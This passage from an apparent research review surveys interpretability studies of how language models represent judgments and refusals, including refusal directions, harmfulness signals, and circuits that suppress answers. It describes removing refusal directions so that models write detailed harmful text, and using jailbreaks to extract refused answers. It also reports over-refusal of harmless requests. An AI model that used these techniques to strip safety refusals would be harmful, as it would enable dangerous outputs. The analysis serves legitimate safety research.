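This is better evidence of a hidden ability than a mask trained on right answers would be, because the filter uses no answers and does not adjust the phases, which already nearly satisfied the equation in the trained networks. The rule must therefore have come from training. The network has no memorized answers to new problems, so its failure on them looks like interference. The irregularities that fit the wrong labels seem to add enough noise to drown out the rule.

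The filter requires knowing what the solution looks like. Liu and Lu also tried a general method that sorts neurons into those used for the rule and those used for memorization. It improved accuracy less because many neurons are used for both.

### A judgment and the word for it

Asking a model whether an answer is "incorrect" instead of "correct" can make its reply much less reliable. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether this wording changes the model's assessment or only its ability to express it. Models answered a question and then judged their own answer. The researchers scored these judgments by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the ranking is mostly backwards.

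They trained a linear probe on the final layer, using the ordinary question. Then they showed the model the same answers under different instructions, such as replying "A" or "B" instead of "Yes" or "No", and recorded how the activations changed. The answer under judgment stayed the same, so these changes should mostly concern how to express the verdict. They fell largely within about eight directions. With *w* as the probe's direction and the columns of *E* as those eight, the isolated judgment uses

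*w*′ = *w* − *EE*ᵀ*w*.

A simplified case shows why this can help. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is +1 if the model classifies the answer as correct and −1 if not, and the second is +1 if it is about to output "Yes" and −1 if "No". If the correct answer is "Yes", a probe that adds the two numbers gives +2 for a correct answer and −2 for an incorrect one. If the question is negated, the correct answer becomes "No", so a correct answer gives +1 and −1, an incorrect one gives −1 and +1, and both add up to 0. A probe that uses only the first number separates correct from incorrect answers in both cases.

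The negated correctness question played no part in finding the eight directions. The table gives average AUROC over 14 combinations of model and dataset.

| Source of the judgment | "Is it correct?" | "Is it incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated verdict | 0.788 | 0.665 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.815 | 0.650 |
| Isolated judgment | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The most striking contrast, 0.802 against 0.650, is between two probes. This contrast does not show that the model's answers failed to reflect information it had internally, because the ordinary probe does worst where the model handles negation correctly. On trivia questions, negation hardly affected Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts (0.855 and 0.853), but the ordinary probe fell to 0.174.

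The evidence for hidden knowledge is the gap between the isolated judgment's score of 0.802 and the stated verdict's 0.665. This gap is much larger in some models. On a broad set of exam questions, the score of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts fell from 0.757 to 0.351 under negation, as if the model often ignored the change from "correct" to "incorrect", while the isolated judgment scored 0.767. When negation led models to contradict their earlier verdicts, the isolated judgment still predicted those earlier verdicts, with an AUROC of 0.953.

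This passes the readout test for suppression. Jang and colleagues also found that steering along the probe's direction shifts the model's verdict on the ordinary question, which suggests that the model uses this information. But they did not run a release test, which would have meant trying to correct the verdict on the negated question by changing the model's activations. The results fit a capability that the model did not use properly, where it made the judgment but failed to turn it into the right word. A strong habit of saying "Yes" to correct answers could also be outcompeting the correct response. The experiments did not identify a component that blocks the judgment.

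### Removing the language of a question

Models usually solve mathematics problems better in English than in Swahili or Telugu. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) proposed in *When Less Language is More* that information about the language disrupts reasoning. They averaged a model's activations for each of 11 languages and found the directions that distinguish these averages. They then removed part of the activations along those directions in the middle layers, and put language information back in the upper layers so that the model would still answer in the right language.

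Average accuracy on grade-school problems rose in all ten models tested. It rose from 69.8% to 70.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, or 26 more correct answers out of 2,750, and from 44.7% to 48.2% in a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the prompt could do the same. They left each problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer into English or Chinese. The table compares the resulting gains, in percentage points, with those of Zhao and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the prompt tests covered nine languages and used different generation settings.

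| Model | Removing language directions | English examples | Chinese examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | +0.94 | +1.78 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3 | +1.27 | +1.87 | −1.73 |
| R1-Distill | +2.40 | +1.07 | +2.58 |
| GLM-Z1 | +1.52 | +6.53 | −0.27 |

The new prompts raised the share of answers in the wrong language by 22 to 95 percentage points. Activation edits can have the same side effect. Of the 37 edits that Punglia and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5, the most accurate raised the share of right answers from 62.8% to 65.8%, but it lowered the share that were both right and in the requested language from 62.6% to 53.8%. The best edit by this stricter measure reached 64.2%, but the researchers picked it using the same questions they scored it on.

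A switch to English output can't explain the original gains, since Zhao and colleagues report that their models kept to the requested language at least about as well as before. The gains might instead come from how the strength of the edit was chosen. Their released code chooses it separately for each language, based on that language's scores. If those scores came from the same 250 questions per language used for the paper's results, much of the improvement could be luck, because picking the highest score favors settings that happened to do well on those questions. Suppose nine settings each changed 20 of the 250 answers independently and at random, with each changed answer as likely to become right as wrong. The best setting would then gain about 2.7 percentage points on average.

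It is also unclear what the edits removed. After Punglia and colleagues completely deleted the language directions at a given layer, a newly trained probe could still identify the language more than 99.7% of the time. So the gains can't come from removing all language information from the model's reasoning, although a particular part of that information might still interfere.

More likely, the model has a capability that the prompt does not fully elicit. When Punglia and colleagues translated the problem itself into English as well, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 27 points. The model could already do much of the mathematics, and this ordinary change to the input brought out far more of that ability than any of the edits did.

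## The internal signals that produce refusal

Developers train chatbots to decline dangerous requests and to admit when they don't know something. The replies often look alike, but the model may be withholding an answer in the first case and usually has no answer to give in the second. Researchers have found some of the internal signals that cause each kind of refusal.

### A direction that causes refusal

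Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream after the request but before the reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

*r* = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests).

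Averaging cancels most of what is particular to each request and leaves what the harmful ones have in common. Any two sets of requests would give some difference, whether or not the model used it, so the team also tested whether *r* affects refusal. Removing *r* from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With *r* added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

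Removing *r* had little effect on other abilities. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell in all five, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Such small side effects are to be expected if removing *r* lifts a specific block, although refusal rates alone don't show that the models had an answer to block.

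The "refusal direction" *r* is named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their method can't separate these possibilities because the models normally refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the two sets differed in both harmfulness and refusal.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model's mistakes help to separate the signal for harmfulness from the signal for refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that models had answered and harmless ones they had refused. They then compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

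At the end of the request, a model's internal activations for harmful requests that it went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for requests that it had answered. Activations for harmless requests that the model refused resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the request, and those for refused requests at the end of the prompt. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one what the model is about to do. In Llama 2, the directions that Zhao and colleagues found at the two positions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

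Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so this result alone couldn't show that the directions do different things. The team therefore described a request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no, so that the correct reply for a harmful request was "Certainly", which sounds like agreement.

| Request described | Normal reply | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
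|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No | No |

The third column is good evidence that the harmfulness direction is not just another refusal direction, because adding a refusal direction should not turn "No" into "Certainly". The last column is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" about the cake to mean that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm. But the refusal direction also produced "No" for the harmful request, where that is the wrong answer, so it may only make negative words more likely. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues agreed that this was possible, and said it was worth asking whether models represent declining to answer at all or only the words used to decline.

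Other results suggest that the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate. Finetuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed how they represented harmfulness. Harmfulness directions also varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. *HARC* (2026) treats the two signals as separable and proposes a training method that ties them together.

When a model refuses a harmless request that it represents as harmless, the refusal is a plausible case of suppression. The model probably could have answered, and its representation of the request gave no grounds for refusing.

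### How many directions

Averaging can only produce one direction for each pair of sets. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used training to search for others and found whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are two such directions, the region between them contains every mixture

*λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂, with *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ at least 0 and not both 0.

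With more directions, the region becomes a many-sided cone. The team also looked for directions that work independently, and found several refusal directions that do. This is a stricter standard than being at right angles, because later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along another even when the two are at right angles.

Wang and Veitch's experiments showed that an optimized edit can work well even in a place with no special role. The cones therefore show that many directions can control refusal, but not that the model normally uses them all. The averaged direction still seems to contain more than refusal, because removing a trained direction in its place reduced the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA by an average of 40% across seven models.

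Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that no single direction accounts for refusal in Qwen3 reasoning models with at least eight billion parameters. Size alone can't explain this, since one direction had a large effect in the 72-billion-parameter model that Arditi and colleagues tested.

Different reasons for refusing also produce different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models refuse or should not simply answer. These included requests involving crime or hate speech, questions with missing information, and questions that treat the model as a person with a body. In Gemma 2, two of the resulting directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly unrelated. The safety directions formed one group, and those for impossible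 or unclear requests formed another.

Yet adding any of these directions raised Gemma's refusal rate by nearly the same amount. Half the test requests were harmful and half were harmless, and they were chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each group. With any one of the 11 directions added, it refused at least 92% of each group. The replies differed mainly in style. The direction for questions about having a body made the model stress that it was not human, and the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

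Directions can differ this much and still have the same effect if they share a component. For example, the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.5. If the first number determines whether the model refuses and the other two affect only the wording, adding either direction makes refusal equally likely but changes the wording differently. The sparse autoencoder features that Joad and colleagues examined are consistent with this explanation: a small set is shared by all kinds of refusal, and many others are specific to a few kinds.

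Their steering results may exaggerate how similar the directions are, because steering pushed most refusal rates close to 100%, where differences are hard to see. An older Qwen model was a clear exception, as the direction for incomplete questions left its refusal rates at 50% and 47%. After the team removed the main safety direction, models still refused about 30% to 50% of impossible or unclear requests, which suggests that those refusals have other causes too. The effect of the removal on safety refusals is less certain, because the paper's text describes a collapse but one of its tables shows a small effect.

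### The "can't answer" circuit

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot model that Anthropic released in 2024, one kind of refusal is the default. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologizes and says it has no record of that person. Features related to sports push it towards naming a sport, but features that represent being unable to answer outweigh them. These "can't answer" features seem to be active by default when a user addresses the model, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

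When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers turn down the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Recognizing the name therefore lets the model answer by releasing an inhibition.

Experiments on these features mostly support this account. Turning up the familiar-name features for the question about Batkin makes the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Turning down the known-answer features for the question about Jordan sometimes produces words such as "Hypothetical". But the changes have to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and turning up the unfamiliar-name features is not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The features identified so far probably make up only part of the mechanism.

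An error in this circuit can produce a hallucination, a confident but made-up answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made the model decline to answer. The familiar name was enough to hold back the refusal, even though the model could not reliably name Karpathy's papers.

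Overriding the default for Batkin gives a similar result. The model answers, but it has no information about Batkin's sport. An intervention that ends a refusal can therefore produce a guess instead of revealing stored information.

Safety refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku combine signals about many separate kinds of danger. The model will advertise bleach or ammonia as a cleaning product, but declines to advertise the two together because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Some of its features respond to particular dangers, such as back doors in software. These activate more general features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. The general features then activate features for refusing. The refusal features fall into several loose groups, which also suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single on-off signal.

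The general features seem to come from finetuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When researchers built dictionaries of features from ordinary pretraining text alone, they found very few for refusal. One hypothesis is that pretraining teaches the model about each danger separately, and finetuning connects these to a general signal for harmful requests. Finetuning may also build on existing refusal behavior, since Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which models refused a substantial share of requests before finetuning. The general signal also depends on the model working out what the user wants, and a later section describes a jailbreak that delays this step.

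### Lack of knowledge and safety compared

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested whether refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a mechanism. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. The four questions in a typical set ask how to find the phone number of a character in a novel, a neighbor, the Library of Congress and the management office of the user's building. Models should refuse the first for lack of knowledge and the second for privacy, and answer the other two.

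Commercial models learn the two kinds of refusal at different stages, often from undisclosed data, so the team also trained its own versions of three models. In one stage, the models learned to decline questions they couldn't answer, and in the other they learned to decline unsafe requests but still answer harmless ones that look similar. The table shows the results for both orders of training.

| Model | Training | General knowledge | Mathematics | Trivia answered correctly | Harmless requests refused |
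|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Original | 62.9% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3 | Knowledge, then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 57.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3 | Safety, then knowledge | 46.6% | 35.3% | 42.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | Original | 69.0% | 62.6% | 45.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | Knowledge, then safety | 70.5% | 70.1% | 44.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | Safety, then knowledge | 61.5% | 60.2% | 41.1% | 65.8% |
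| Gemma 2 | Original | 71.2% | 47.6% | 68.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 2 | Knowledge, then safety | 69.6% | 51.8% | 67.5% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 2 | Safety, then knowledge | 60.3% | 45.3% | 43.6% | 84.2% |

When safety came first, every model lost some general ability, gave fewer correct answers, and refused far more harmless requests than it did with the other order. On trivia questions, refusals replaced many of the correct answers. Llama's right answers fell by 15.3 points relative to the other order and its wrong answers by 3.7, while its refusals rose by 19.0. Gemma's right answers fell by 23.9 points and its refusals rose by 21.2. This looks more like withholding than forgetting, although nobody tried to recover the missing answers. Qwen lost fewer right answers, and wrong answers replaced them while its refusals stayed the same.

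Son and colleagues suggest that safety training, when it comes first, suppresses responses in general before knowledge training can make refusal more selective. Another possible reason that ending with safety training works better is that it corrects the overcaution caused by knowledge training. Knowledge training alone raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests to 59.6% and cut its mathematics score to 42.3%, while safety training alone lowered those refusals to 12.4%. This correction can't explain everything, since Llama's general-knowledge score of 46.6% was lower than after either kind of training alone.

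For each kind of refusal, the team calculated a direction by subtracting activations on the matched answerable questions. At the layer where they agreed most, the two directions had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in all six models, original and retrained. The paper also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along their common direction, but this follows from the first figure. For two directions of length 1 with similarity *c*, that share is

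√((1 + *c*) / 2),

which would be 0.71 even if the directions were unrelated.

The overlap is also uneven. A probe trained to recognize safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 81% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal. The knowledge probe may also have learned to detect unfamiliar names, much as the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do, which would be little help with a question about a real neighbor.

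In the last layer of the retrained Llama, the shared direction favors words such as "sorry" and disfavors "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separates words about what is currently available from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason, since the part specific to knowledge refusals stands out only in the final layers. But the gap between the two probes already exists in early layers, so the model must represent some difference between the cases long before it chooses its words.

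### What the signal does to the answer

Most of these experiments measured whether a model refused, not whether it had an answer to suppress. There is no answer to a question about a fictional person's phone number, but a model that refuses a dangerous request may contain a great deal of information about the subject. Both refusals involve much the same signal, so the signal's strength doesn't indicate whether the model is suppressing any knowledge.

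A signal can cause a model to refuse without affecting its knowledge of the answer. The model might never start to work out the answer, or it might work it out fully and still apologize because the apology gets a higher score, as in the competitions described in the previous section. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, models produced detailed harmful text, so they could still use at least some of the relevant knowledge. But this doesn't show how much of the answer a model works out during an ordinary refusal. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the idea that safety training changes a model's output more than its underlying representations as a hypothesis about particular models. Testing it means looking for the answer inside a model while it refuses, which is easiest with multiple-choice questions because the possible answers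 are known in advance.

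## What happens to the answer when a model refuses

If a user states a harmful purpose before asking a multiple-choice question, Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks a wrong option instead of declining to answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *Circuits Updates*) used this behavior to look for the withheld answer inside the model. They compiled 129 two-option questions, all of which the model answered correctly when they were asked alone. After a statement of harmful intent, it answered only 48.1% correctly.

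That is 62 right answers, where random guessing would give 64 or 65 on average. A model that worked out each answer and deliberately gave the other one would score close to zero. A score near chance suggests that the model lost the answer during its computation, but a model that deliberately answered half the questions wrong would get a similar score. Goel and colleagues therefore examined the attention heads that normally pick the answer. They describe the work as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might share for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

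### How the model normally finds the right option

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had already traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers an ordinary multiple-choice question. One question asked when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. The model activates a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of 1945, and other features at the end of the prompt represent the need to give a multiple-choice answer. When both are present, a fairly small group of attention heads attends to the option marked as correct and copies its letter forward. Moving the "correct answer" feature to a different option changed which letter the model favored.

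Where a head attends depends on a query, computed at the current position, and a key, computed at each earlier position. Both positions hold sums of features, so the attention score for an earlier position splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*ᵢ *k*ⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ,

where *q*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* at the current position, *k*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j* at the earlier one, and *m*ᵢⱼ depends only on the head's weights. (The full score also has terms for constant biases and for whatever the features fail to capture.) A standard formula then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. A pair with a negative *m*ᵢⱼ makes the head attend less to that position.

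### A refusal signal in the attention

After a harmful statement, the "correct answer" feature was weaker overall, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The heads that normally fetch the right letter no longer did so reliably, and gave both options similar attention, often slightly more to the wrong one. This rules out the explanation that the heads fetch the right letter and a later layer swaps it for the other.

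Goel and colleagues traced most of the disruption to a single feature. They call it "refuse and redirect" because, on ordinary text, it is active when an assistant notices harm in a request and offers something safer. On the query side, it lowers a head's attention to tokens that activate harm-detection features. In a typical answer-selecting head, its interaction with those features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Its interaction with the "correct answer" features was negligible, so it directs attention away from text that looks harmful, whether or not that text is correct.

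Lowering both options' scores by the same amount would not change the shares of attention, which depend only on the difference between the scores. This mechanism can produce wrong answers only if the harm-detection features are stronger on the right option, perhaps because a true answer is more useful to someone planning harm. The table illustrates this with invented scores and shows the accuracy the team measured in each situation.

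| Situation | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Attention to right option | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3 | 1 | 88% | 100% |
| Harmful purpose stated | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 50% | 48.1% |
| "Refuse and redirect" counteracted | 3 | 1 | 88% | 93% |
| Harm detection lowered on right option | 3 | 0.5 | 92% | No consistent recovery |
| Harm detection raised on wrong option | 0.5 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | 88% | 81% |

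Counteracting "refuse and redirect" raised the number of right answers from 62 to about 120. Applying the change only to the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the feature lowers accuracy through attention. The recovered accuracy matches the share of cases (93%) in which the model still marked the right option, but these are separate measurements, and Goel and colleagues do not say whether the same nine or so questions were missed in both.

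If harm-detection features on the right option cause the wrong answers, turning them down there should help, but the fourth row of the table shows that it did not consistently do so. Making the wrong option look more harmful did help, though it required changes at earlier layers, and at more of them, than counteracting "refuse and redirect" did. One explanation Goel and colleagues offer is that harm detection is spread across many features and layers. If five features each contribute −0.5 to the right option's score, removing one leaves that score at 1, and the right option gets only 62% of the attention. Counteracting "refuse and redirect" cancels all five contributions at once, and a large enough increase in a single harm feature on the wrong option can outweigh them. The team also found that parts of the activations not captured by their features interact with "refuse and redirect", so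 the asymmetry between the two options remains unexplained.

### How strong the evidence for suppression is

This experiment passes the release test more convincingly than most in earlier sections. The experimenters reduced one feature on every question, without using the right answers. That change can't supply the correct choice between two options 120 times out of 129, and the gain is too large to explain by luck in choosing the feature. Raising harm detection on the wrong option is weaker evidence, because the experimenters had to know which option was wrong.

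The controls are more limited, because Goel and colleagues compared the strength of the interaction with that of random pairs of features but did not report results from steering with random features. An interaction 3.4 standard deviations below average is also not very unusual in a large dictionary of features. If the strengths followed a bell curve, about one pair in 3,000 would be that far below average, and such a dictionary contains many millions of pairs. The steering result therefore matters more than the interaction strength.

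Another challenge concerns the "correct answer" feature, which the team used as a sign of what the model takes to be true. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that a transformer can't mark an option as correct if the question comes after the options, because earlier positions have no access to later ones. Yet in three tests with Llama 3 models, nearly the same heads contributed most to the right answer whether the question or the options came first. On easy science questions, putting the options first lowered the accuracy of the largest model tested only from 98.6% to 91.8%. The post covers one family of models and only the heads' direct effects on the output, and it acknowledges that models may still use such a feature where they can. The results suggest that the feature doesn't fully capture how a model picks an option, but the recovery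 to 93% doesn't depend on it.

The base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. Later training must therefore have either created the mechanism or extended an existing one to this kind of question, but Goel and colleagues could not tell which.

The same feature may also contribute to more familiar refusals. When a user lists medical symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, the model usually tells them to see a doctor, and a feature for lists of symptoms interacts negatively with "refuse and redirect" in a similar way. The team saw a related pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one. They did not test whether counteracting the feature makes the model answer in these cases.

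### Survey answers behind a refusal

In another study, the models could refuse in words, as chatbots usually do. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models how people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa would answer 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, including ones on homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the most neutral ones.

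A refusal normally starts with a word such as "I", but the model also gives a logit to every other token, including the numbers on the answer scale. Zahraei and colleagues took the probabilities of the valid numbers at that point, rescaled them to add up to 1, and calculated the average answer. They then scored it against the survey:

score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option).

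For example, suppose that a model starts to refuse and gives the options 1 to 4 probabilities of only 0.2%, 0.3%, 1.5% and 1.0%. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these become 6.7%, 10%, 50% and 33.3%, which makes the average answer 3.1. If people in that country averaged 3.0, the score is 1 − 0.1/3, or about 0.97. This readout uses the model's own output weights, so there is no trained probe that could have learned the answer by itself.

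Withheld answers to sensitive questions scored 0.718 on average, and freely given ones scored 0.690. The withheld answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 models that had been through alignment training. Zahraei and colleagues call this an alignment veto, meaning that the model forms an accurate answer but safety training blocks it at the output.

They support this with the training history of OLMo-32B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage.

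| Stage of training | Sensitive questions refused | Score on the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After training on example answers | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After training on preferred answers | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled from the second stage to the last, while the answers the model gave became no less accurate. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training added a filter without damaging what the model had learned. But these scores cover only the questions that the model still answered. If training had erased what the model knew about a third of the questions and taught it to refuse exactly those, its score on the rest would not have changed. Some "refusals" are also probably just failures to produce a usable number, since the base model's refusal rate was 20.5% before anyone had trained it to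 refuse.

### Are the withheld answers really better?

The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. Part of it may come from comparing averages with single answers. If a model is evenly split between 2 and 3 and people average 2.5, the model's average gets a perfect score, but either single answer gets 0.83. Zahraei and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using averages for both groups within each question. The withheld answers still scored 0.025 higher, but with only 29 questions the evidence is modest (p = 0.025).

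Zahraei and colleagues checked their choice of questions by having three language models rate all 864 for sensitivity. This produced a wider set of 222, including the original 29, on which the average gap was zero. They take this to mean that the veto applies only to subjects that safety training directly targets. They may be right, but the small effect in the original 29 may also have been partly luck, since it disappeared in the larger set.

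Another measure, which compares the model's whole spread of probabilities with the spread of people's answers, did hold up on the wider set. The withheld answers were closer to the survey on both sets of questions. However, models usually put most of their probability on one option, while people disagree. If refusing only evens out the small probabilities left for the numbers, those probabilities will look more like survey results without containing any more knowledge. Within individual models, the withheld answers were closer in 11 of 17 cases for the original questions, which could easily be chance.

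Comparing withheld and given answers within each question also does not remove differences between countries. Palestine had both the highest accuracy and the highest refusal rate, and Algeria had the lowest accuracy. Suppose a model scores 0.73 for one country and 0.53 for another, whether or not it refuses. If it refuses 35% of the time for the first and 15% for the second, its withheld answers will average 0.67 and its given answers 0.62. That gap is twice as large as in the paired comparison, even though refusing has no effect on accuracy in this example. One solution would be to sample several replies to each prompt and compare answers within the same model, question and country.

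The readout is sensitive to wording. Reversing the order of the answer options for one model, Tulu-3, changed a question's score by an average of 0.147, up or down. The net effect was an average increase of 0.070, nearly three times the paired gap. Zahraei and colleagues recommend using the readout only for groups of questions. They also report that it matched the model's actual answer in 92.5% of answered cases, but many of those replies probably began with the number, so this is weak evidence that the readout works during a refusal.

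Human reviewers found that 27% of a sample of replies labeled as refusals did contain an answer, often after a long disclaimer. When the team excluded replies that looked mislabeled in this way, the paired gap on the 29 questions rose from 0.025 to 0.030 (p = 0.003), which strengthens their case.

Withheld answers don't have to be better than given ones to count as suppressed, though. If they were only as good, as the zero gap on the wider set suggests, the model would still be holding back answers it could have given. But their score of 0.718 hasn't been compared with the score for uninformed guessing. A model that spreads its probability evenly has an average answer in the middle of the scale. That scores 0.83, well above 0.718, if people average 3.0 on a four-point scale, but only 0.51 if they average 1.1 on a ten-point scale, as Libyans did on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Without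 the average score of such guesses over the same refused questions, it is hard to say how much knowledge 0.718 represents. The withheld answers also carried only a weak signal about the country named in the prompt, so much of their accuracy may come from general expectations about the region.

### Attempts to release the survey answers

Zahraei and colleagues then looked for a feature that causes the veto. In Tulu-3, they found one that was active on 28.6% of sensitive questions and on none of the neutral ones. Switching it off raised the model's predicted answer on sensitive questions by an average of 0.29 points across 30 separately trained sparse autoencoders, but the effect was positive in only 16 of them. Switching it off had no effect on neutral questions, as expected for a feature that is inactive on them.

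A higher number is also not necessarily more accurate, and the experiment did not measure whether the model stopped refusing. In OLMo and Llama, the equivalent features barely distinguished sensitive questions from others, and removing them had no reliable effect, so the feature is at best a candidate for one model.

Experiments on generated text come closer to a release test. In Llama 3.1, adding a refusal direction raised refusals from 15% to 100%, and subtracting it reduced them to zero. But the test had only 20 items, and the unmodified model refused three of them, so subtraction could release at most three answers. At one of the strengths that eliminated refusals, 11 of the 20 replies were incoherent.

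Tulu-3 refused more often, but its refusals were easy to disrupt. Removing the refusal direction at the most effective layer ended all of them, while removing random directions at the same layer ended about 88%. In Llama, removing the refusal direction was not significantly more effective than removing random directions at any layer. The control test from the first section therefore gives little support to the idea that this particular direction holds back the answers.

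Tulu-3 also refused some questions about one country but answered them about another. Copying activations from the answered case into the refused one made the model answer in 42 of 48 cases, while copying in the other direction made it refuse in only seven. If the activations from the refused case carried a signal strong enough to block an answer, copying them should have caused more refusals. The imbalance fits the random-direction result, which suggests that many kinds of disturbance can end a refusal in this model. The activations copied into the refused case also came from a question about a different country, so the resulting answer may have come from that question.

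Rewording the prompt gives cleaner evidence because it doesn't directly edit the activations. Models refused 24.1% of sensitive questions when asked to imagine being an average person in the country, but only 17.6% when asked how that person would answer, and their answers were slightly more accurate with the second wording. Zahraei and colleagues had predicted that if the second wording released accurate answers, the answers still hidden by refusals would be less accurate. They found this only for sensitive questions. The models could therefore give at least some of the answers they had withheld, but the result is as consistent with the first prompt failing to elicit a capability as with a filter blocking it.

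Zahraei and colleagues accept that training may both block answers and weaken the knowledge behind them. In the late layers of the aligned models, their probes for differences between countries did worse than guessing the average. This could mean that training erased some of the knowledge, but they had no base model to compare against.

### When removing a refusal gives a wrong answer

Work on other subjects also suggests that refused answers often remain recoverable. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied numerical estimates that three small chat models normally refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ. They used jailbreaks to get each model's numbers, then trained linear probes to predict those numbers from the model's activations on a harmless sentence about the country. The predictions correlated with the jailbroken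 answers at above 0.8 across the models. Probes trained on the original base models sometimes worked on the chat versions too, so some of the information had survived the later training.

The aim was to recover what the models would say, whether or not it was true. The activations did not come from a refusal, so the experiment can't show that a model has already computed the number when it refuses. A probe could also succeed by detecting something related, such as the country's wealth, that the model uses to make up an estimate when pushed to answer.

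Removing a refusal can also damage the answer. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, removed a direction for political sensitivity from four models and asked them about events that the Chinese government censors. Across three of the models, 17 of 32 replies were accurate and seven were partly accurate, compared with 15 accurate and five partly accurate before the change. These models already gave most of the accurate answers before the change, so there were few more to release.

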